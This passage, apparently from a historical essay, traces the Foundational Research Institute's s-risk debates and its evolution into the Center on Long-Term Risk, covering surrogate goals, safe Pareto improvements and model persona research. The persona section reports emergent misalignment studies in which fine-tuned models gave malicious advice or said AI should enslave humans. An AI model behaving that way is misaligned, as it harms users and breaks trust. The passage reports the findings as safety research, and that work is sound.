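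Dai replied that something can be harder to achieve without being worth less once achieved. The extra things people value might be complicated to specify but require little matter or energy. Althaus's argument is about how probable good and bad outcomes are, so it can show that bad outcomes are more likely without showing that they are any worse.

Carl Shulman disputed the depth. In a 2012 essay, he had argued that pleasure and pain should take about the same energy to produce. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, the essay also introduced the words "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for the equivalent with pain.

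On LessWrong, cousin_it said that creating one universe full of pleasure and another full of pain feels strongly negative overall. Shulman answered that people who make this comparison tend not to imagine pleasures as intense as the pains. He accepted that with current technology it is easier to torture someone than to make them equally happy, which he attributed to evolution. Animals look for shortcuts to pleasure but not to pain, so evolution put more limits on pleasure, such as boredom and fullness. Shulman thought that someone with full control over a nervous system could strengthen pleasures until people would accept about one second of the worst pain in exchange for one second of pleasure.

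cousin_it granted that one could build minds like this but doubted that people would, on reflection, care about them enough to give them the universe. Shulman replied that never having tasted chocolate or gone skiing is no reason to think these pleasures worthless. cousin_it was more cautious about new experiences that could radically change a person's later decisions, and they didn't reach agreement.

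The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) published a reply to Shulman's essay in August, after discussions with Daniel and Gloor. His main complaint was that nobody had explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compared Shulman's question to asking whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride. He added that even if Shulman were right about energy, hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to build. His objection about units is also a problem for cousin_it's claim that an s-risk is a million times as bad, which requires some way of comparing amounts of suffering with amounts of everything else.

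Gloor didn't find the argument from energy efficiency convincing, but he accepted that x-risks were probably more important for people who did, because more futures would be optimized for good outcomes than for bad ones. He thought the choice between working on s-risks and x-risks depended on how much weight a person gives to suffering.

### Whether to answer the moral questions now

Christiano asked whether someone who cares only about suffering should want more advanced civilisations that hate suffering to exist. Such civilisations would try to prevent suffering, but they would also give others a reason to create it, since a threat to cause suffering works only on those who want to avoid it.

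Dai saw no point in answering such questions before people knew far more about ethics and decision theory. He wanted to keep civilisation going until then. A well-designed AI could consider the matter without hurry, and could still change course if it found that civilisations like ours increase suffering.

Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone committed to a suffering-focused view, who would expect a typical additional civilisation to make things worse. Dai thought it just as plausible that civilisations that hate suffering reduce the total amount of it, so he would wait even if he cared only about suffering. Gloor raised the concern that some parts of an AI, such as its decision theory, may be important and difficult to get exactly right. Waiting works only if whoever controls the future can still correct earlier mistakes, which is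 doubtful in Daniel's accident scenarios.

Gloor also explained that altruists focused on suffering have a reason to get others to take a position early, before those people put their effort into ensuring humanity's survival. Altruists who think good futures are about as good as bad ones are bad have a reason to recommend more reflection first. He saw an advantage in recommending reflection, because everyone could work together on safe AI that helps people think through their values.

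Christiano proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them, while altruists focused on suffering would do fewer things that make the destruction of the world more likely. The best direct measure he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he considered this less urgent than AI alignment. Research to find better measures seemed more promising to him, and he thought it probably deserved some resources even from people who weigh suffering and pleasure in the usual way. Sotala jokingly accepted, writing, "I support this compromise and agree not to destroy the world." Dai, who had long seen the two kinds of work as much the same, also thought the AI safety community might now be large enough for some people to specialise in s-risks.

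### Johnson's critique of FRI's view of consciousness

In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group developing a mathematical theory of consciousness, criticised FRI in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (Johnson, 2017). He quoted from Daniel's talk and described Daniel as FRI's executive director, but he mainly criticised Tomasik's philosophy of mind. Tomasik held that consciousness is nothing more than certain processes in the brain, and that "consciousness", like "life", is a word with fuzzy boundaries. On this view, people have to decide for themselves which processes count as suffering.

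Johnson argued that this leaves FRI with no way to settle its most important questions. Tomasik believed that many animals suffer, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held a similar view of the mind, was confident that they don't. If the theory can't settle whether dogs suffer, Johnson wrote, it has no chance with simulated brains or alien forms of intelligence. He also warned that believing both that eliminating suffering is critically important and that each person must define suffering for themselves could justify almost anything.

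Daniel had read a draft and replied that Tomasik's concept of suffering was no vaguer than the concept of a table, which people use without difficulty. Johnson answered that words lose their meaning when people take them far from their ordinary use, and that FRI wanted to apply "suffering" to AIs and even video game characters. Daniel's comparison works well for familiar cases of suffering. It is less helpful for new kinds of mind, because whether a program suffers could matter far more than whether a flat rock counts as a table.

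Johnson's most fundamental objection was that no physical object runs one definite program. The movements in a shaken bag of popcorn could count as a simulation of someone being tortured under a sufficiently contrived interpretation, but not under another. If suffering is a kind of computation, whether it occurs depends on the interpretation. Tomasik replied in private correspondence that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed and asked FRI to work out which ones.

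In the comments, an FRI researcher, speaking personally, wrote that much of the institute's work didn't presuppose Tomasik's view, so it was inaccurate to say that the view was holding back progress. That seems right for research on conflict between AIs, which would be worth preventing on almost any theory of consciousness. Johnson's challenge is more serious for proposals like the one in Daniel's talk to stop an escaped AI from creating sentient programs, because designers would need a way to recognise such programs. Johnson's own institute had not solved this problem either. It proposed that the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of a mathematical object representing it, but Johnson acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the proposal's predictions were correct.

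### Evidence of wider influence

Johnson, one of the few outsiders to comment on FRI's influence at the time, wrote that if people were starting to think s-risks worth considering, FRI deserved much of the credit. Most other evidence comes from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In its *Annual Review 2017*, EAF reported that the topic had received "considerable attention" in effective altruism after Daniel's talk and that other organisations had taken it up. EAF also wrote that it had developed and introduced the concept "last year". If this means 2017, it is wrong, since Althaus and Gloor had published their article in September 2016.

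The only organisation EAF named was the Global Priorities Institute, a new research centre at Oxford. According to EAF, the centre's research agenda cited FRI's work and covered how valuable the long-term future is and how great the danger is that it will turn out very badly. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill wrote the agenda, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), mainly for academics and tried to choose topics that were especially important, tractable or neglected. The citation meant that FRI's questions had reached academic philosophers, but didn't mean they shared its priorities. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), by Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, included a section on whether humanity's continued existence is good or bad overall, a broader question than how to prevent s-risks.

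Daniel also spoke elsewhere in 2017. He lectured on the AI safety landscape at a workshop on reliable AI in Zurich, organised by a local group in MIRIx, a programme supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He joined the economist Robin Hanson on a panel about how progress in AI will change the world. With two EAF colleagues, he gave workshops at a seminar on effective altruism for more than 120 people at the Studienstiftung, Germany's most prestigious scholarship foundation. EAF's descriptions of these events don't mention s-risks, so the events are better evidence of Daniel's wider role in effective altruism and AI safety than of interest in s-risks.

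A year later, a reader of EAF's plans for 2019 asked for evidence that its research had been useful. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) offered two public examples: the Oxford agenda and the positive reception of Daniel's talk on LessWrong. It added that researchers at other organisations working on existential risk had usually been positive in person. Some people had also told EAF that its presentation of its research was too long and too broad, and that readers might dismiss the ideas because they sounded absurd.

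## From FRI to the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2018 to 2026

### Plans for 2018

When the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned FRI's work for 2018, it thought it had already made s-risks "a possibly important focus area" in effective altruism. It set aside CHF 318,188 for FRI, a third of its total budget, and expected the institute to have the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff. EAF thought FRI could make a difference by researching which causes and careers people with suffering-focused views should choose, and by raising awareness of s-risks, as Daniel's talk had done, so that academics and other effective altruist organisations would work on them too.

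The research topics were broad. FRI's staff wanted to know how people's views on population ethics change as they learn the arguments, and which decision theory an AI should follow. They also planned further work on tranquilism, Gloor's view that an experience is as good as it can be if nothing about it bothers the person having it. They were also interested in "multiverse-wide cooperation", the idea that people should cooperate with similar agents in parts of the universe they can never affect, because their own choice is evidence of what those agents will choose. Only one of the six headings, "worst-case AI safety", was directly about making AI less likely to cause vast suffering.

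### Baumann and surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann did much to make this programme more concrete. His *S-risk FAQ*, listed under 2017 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* catalogue, still used the earlier definition of s-risks. He then turned to threats, which Sotala and Gloor had identified as a danger for any AI with the goal of reducing suffering.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are bargaining over resources, and A cares about the welfare of simulated people. B threatens to torture a large number of them unless A gives up its share. If A wrongly thinks B is bluffing and refuses, B carries out the torture, although neither side wanted it for its own sake.

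Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggested that an agent like A should add a "meaningless" surrogate goal to its values beforehand. For example, A might come to care slightly more about preventing anybody from building a certain useless metal cube than about preventing the torture. B would then do best to threaten to build the cube. A would give in and the two sides would misjudge each other as often as before, but a failed negotiation would result in a cube instead of torture.

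A surrogate goal therefore doesn't make A better at resisting threats. If it did, B would be worse off and would go back to threatening the simulated people. Baumann calls this requirement "threatener-neutrality".

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work at the institute in 2016, and Baumann coined the term. The page dates Baumann's post to 2017, but the institute's blog archive dates it to February 2018. Baumann cross-posted it from his own website, which may explain the difference.

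Baumann soon described an important obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. The two sides usually don't know enough about each other to make threats against the surrogate goal exactly as attractive as threats against the original one. B may know much better than A how much B would lose by carrying out a threat, for example through damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. Baumann (2019) modeled this case mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

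Some invented numbers show the difficulty. A successful threat is worth 10 to B, and A gives in half the time. B loses 2 by torturing simulated people if it has no reputation to protect and 8 if it has one, and A can't tell which is the case. Threatening people therefore gains B an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 without a reputation and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 with one. B loses 2 by building the cube in either case.

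No single policy works both when B has a reputation to protect and when it doesn't. If A keeps giving in half the time, a threat against the cube is worth 4 to B even if B has a reputation. B used to gain only 1, so it has more reason to make threats. If A instead gives in a quarter of the time, the gain falls back to 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1, but if B has no reputation to protect, it would rather threaten people than the cube and gain 4.

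In 2019 Baumann took a different approach to the common complaint that each s-risk scenario is very speculative. In his post *Risk factors for s-risks*, he borrowed the idea of risk factors from disaster prevention. Bad governance, for example, may not cause a disaster, but it makes the damage worse by hindering an effective response. Baumann looked for conditions that would similarly make s-risks more likely or more severe. This makes the case for action less dependent on any one scenario, though deciding what counts as a risk factor still takes some idea of how s-risks come about.

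### From a broad concern to AI conflict

By the end of 2018 the list of topics was much shorter, and population ethics was no longer on it. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned to work in 2019 on decision theory and bargaining for AI, fail-safe measures, and macrostrategy, the study of what most affects the long-term future. EAF gave surrogate goals as its example of a fail-safe measure, which put Baumann's proposal under the heading Gloor had introduced in 2016. When a reader asked what EAF's research offered that nobody else's did, EAF answered that its philosophical focus led in practice to "a particular focus on conflict involving AI systems".

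Under "Mistakes", EAF wrote that it had not given enough priority to pulling together its internal research and publishing an agenda, which would probably have helped researchers inside and outside the organisation coordinate. It handed most of its community building in German-speaking countries to other groups.

The agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, came out around the start of 2020. Its main author was Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics. The preface, which the Effective Altruism Foundation quoted in its plans for 2020, lists the same three routes to an s-risk as Daniel's talk: malevolence, accident and conflict. It describes conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected of these, and says that threats against altruistic values may be one of the largest sources of expected suffering. Christiano had made a related point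 about threats in 2017, on LessWrong.

Clifton's agenda drew on economics and international relations as well as computer science. Some of its questions were about the world in which powerful AI will arrive, such as whether one system will dominate and whether attack will be easier than defence. Others were about bargaining, including how AI systems might make commitments that others can believe and whether surrogate goals or other mechanisms could keep failed negotiations from becoming destructive. Researchers could already study part of this by training existing learning systems to cooperate in games where each has a reason not to.

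The agenda left out near misses, the possible rights of digital minds, and malevolent people, though EAF still called all three very important. It set out what the group would mostly work on, but contained no argument that the accidents in Gloor's report and Daniel's talk had become less worrying.

In May 2019, EAF tested its ideas on outsiders at a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On average, they rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. This is a more direct sign of interest from AI researchers than anything EAF had reported after Daniel's talk, but people who accept such an invitation are likely to be sympathetic. EAF also said it had again produced less written research than it intended.

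### Guidelines on writing about s-risks

According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), people working on s-risks had collaborated very little with people working on existential risks until 2018. EAF had responded to feedback by doing less public advocacy for its moral views and more research. In 2019 it went further and worked with Nick Beckstead, who was then in charge of effective altruism grants at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, to develop guidelines for authors.

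Beckstead's guidelines encouraged authors to mention concerns that matter to people focused on s-risks, including futures in which humanity survives but things go badly. EAF's guidelines, meant for authors who were pessimistic about the far future, recommended more nuance, attention to moral uncertainty and cooperation, and a focus on practical questions where possible. EAF felt responsible for ensuring that anyone persuaded by its writing would also share its commitment against violence.

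A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the exchange was lopsided. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have a reason to worry about s-risks, so they give up little by mentioning them. But in its guidelines, EAF asked authors with suffering-focused views to "include some of the best arguments against these positions". The commenter accepted that the guidelines might bring s-risks more attention, but thought that anyone who wanted to promote suffering-focused views could see the guidelines as a loss.

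EAF replied that both sets of guidelines asked people to represent their own views honestly and to mention arguments important to others. It thought balanced writing would also persuade more people in effective altruism. The commenter had once suspected EAF of making concessions in return for grants. Money did play some part, since EAF expected the guidelines to attract interest from funders and gave as an example the $1 million over two years that Open Philanthropy awarded it in 2019. But EAF didn't describe the grant as part of a bargain. It conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner.

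### The change of name

On 6 March 2020, FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and EAF stopped using its own name except for its legal entities. The organisation had moved from Berlin to London a few months earlier. The announcement, Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), explains that FRI's name seemed confusing and too grand for such a small group. British law also restricts the word "institute", and the group made grants and gave career advice as well as doing research. EAF had given up community building, so its name no longer fitted, and people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

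The staff and their supporters came up with more than 600 possible names. They left "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics and others outside effective altruism associated the word with charity or activism on present-day problems. They used it in the tagline and mission statement instead.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF stopped operating in 2025. CLR spent about £2.36 million in 2024, far more than FRI's budget for 2018, though its work now also includes grants to other researchers.

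### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are the clearest link between FRI's early work and CLR's current research. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the idea into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In the paper, people have representatives play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions beforehand. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to agents' bargaining strategies that makes every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. CLR traces the subject from Oesterheld's 2016 work through Baumann's work to this theory, and says that the 2020 agenda still influences its research in this area.

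DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, gives another example besides surrogate goals. Two AI systems agree that if they can't reach a deal, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. Suppose a real war over 100 units of some resource would destroy half of it and leave the two sides with 30 and 20. If the simulated war ends with the same ratio, they can split all 100 units 60 to 40. Both gain, provided the simulation doesn't contain beings who suffer. They also don't have to agree on whether the split is fair, which is useful because even very capable systems might disagree about fairness.

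The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same, after which neither can back down.

Safe Pareto improvements help everybody, and DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use them without any encouragement, but gives several reasons why they might not. If a failed negotiation would do less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more, so the other side may refuse the arrangement. The parties might also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt.

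DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé have proved that, under certain conditions, each agent will prefer to take part. Their agents are programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate if their first choices clash. The proof makes assumptions about what the agents believe, and it requires that they commit at the same time and can check how another program would have acted in other circumstances. Real AI systems may not satisfy these conditions, and one aim of the 2026 agenda is to find out which are necessary.

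Developers could also rule out such arrangements by accident. For example, they might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for this case. CLR plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to propose precautions to AI companies that are easy to adopt. DiGiovanni acknowledges that results from today's models may not carry over to later ones.

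### Model personas

In its other main programme, CLR studies how character traits arise in language models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* defines a persona as a collection of traits that tend to occur together. CLR's earlier experiments measured traits that could make s-risks more likely, especially through conflict. CLR now puts more effort into understanding where spite, sadism and punitiveness come from and how to prevent them. It also considers AIs that might want to create suffering outside any conflict.

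The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which researchers including CLR's Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke reported in 2025. They trained models on examples in which users were given code with security flaws without warning. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, or said that AI should enslave humans. The most affected models did this in up to half of cases. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, so the models seem to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

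Anders Cairns Woodruff, a CLR summer fellow, found a weaker effect from harmless training data. After being trained to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 16 percent of the time on the same kind of test.

Tan and colleagues also developed a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. In one demonstration, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Once the instruction was removed, the model answered in English but still used capitals. Their preferred explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In 2026, CLR researchers reported that prompts resembling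 the original instruction can still bring the trait back.

Daniel had thought evil intent was the least likely route to an s-risk because he didn't expect anybody to build an AI that wanted suffering. Emergent misalignment weakens this argument, because malicious behaviour can appear without anyone wanting it. Hostile answers in a test are still far from a lasting aim of causing suffering on a cosmic scale. CLR accepts that it has no access to the systems it worries about and that no particular path to catastrophe stands out, so it prefers research that would be useful in many scenarios.

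The persona work's origins in FRI's concerns are less clear than those of safe Pareto improvements. CLR presents the work as following on from the measurement of traits relevant to conflict. It also resembles a plan for 2021, excerpted on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* page, that made malevolence a second focus and proposed investigating how AI systems could come to prefer creating suffering. That is close to the question CLR now studies, but a direct link between the two is an inference. A connection with Gloor's fail-safe measures is also an inference, although CLR reasons much as he did when it says that, if AI does end up misaligned, indifference to humans would be better than malice.

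The persona research has also brought CLR closer to ordinary AI safety. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment, and CLR expects that preventing malicious personas would reduce existential risks as well as s-risks. FRI had hoped in 2018 to inspire research elsewhere, and CLR has done so on this subject. But that success weakens the old argument that work on it is neglected, because large companies now have their own reasons to study the problem.

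### Daniel's later career

Daniel left to work on other parts of effective altruism. He joined the first group in the research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later helped manage the programme. He was then chief of staff to Will MacAskill for *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on why people should care about the long-term future, and chaired a fund that supports effective altruist projects.

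In November 2022 Daniel moved to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. There he worked to increase the number of people and organisations that deal with global catastrophic risks, and he was also chief of staff for a time. He is now a senior program officer for special projects on short timelines, the possibility that very advanced AI will arrive soon.

Daniel says he doesn't endorse the suffering-focused stance of the organisation he once ran. He has also written that some efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction are robustly positive, which many people with strongly suffering-focused views would dispute. None of this shows that he changed his mind. In 2017 he thought that life on Earth had so far contained more bad than good, but someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could think the same. No known statement of his from that time commits him to a suffering-focused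 view.

He has nevertheless kept a formal role at CLR as a trustee. The Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* register dates his appointment to 13 September 2021, and CLR's *Team* page still listed him in November 2026. Baumann is also a trustee, and Tomasik and Oesterheld are advisors. Daniel's employer, Coefficient Giving, is one of CLR's institutional donors.
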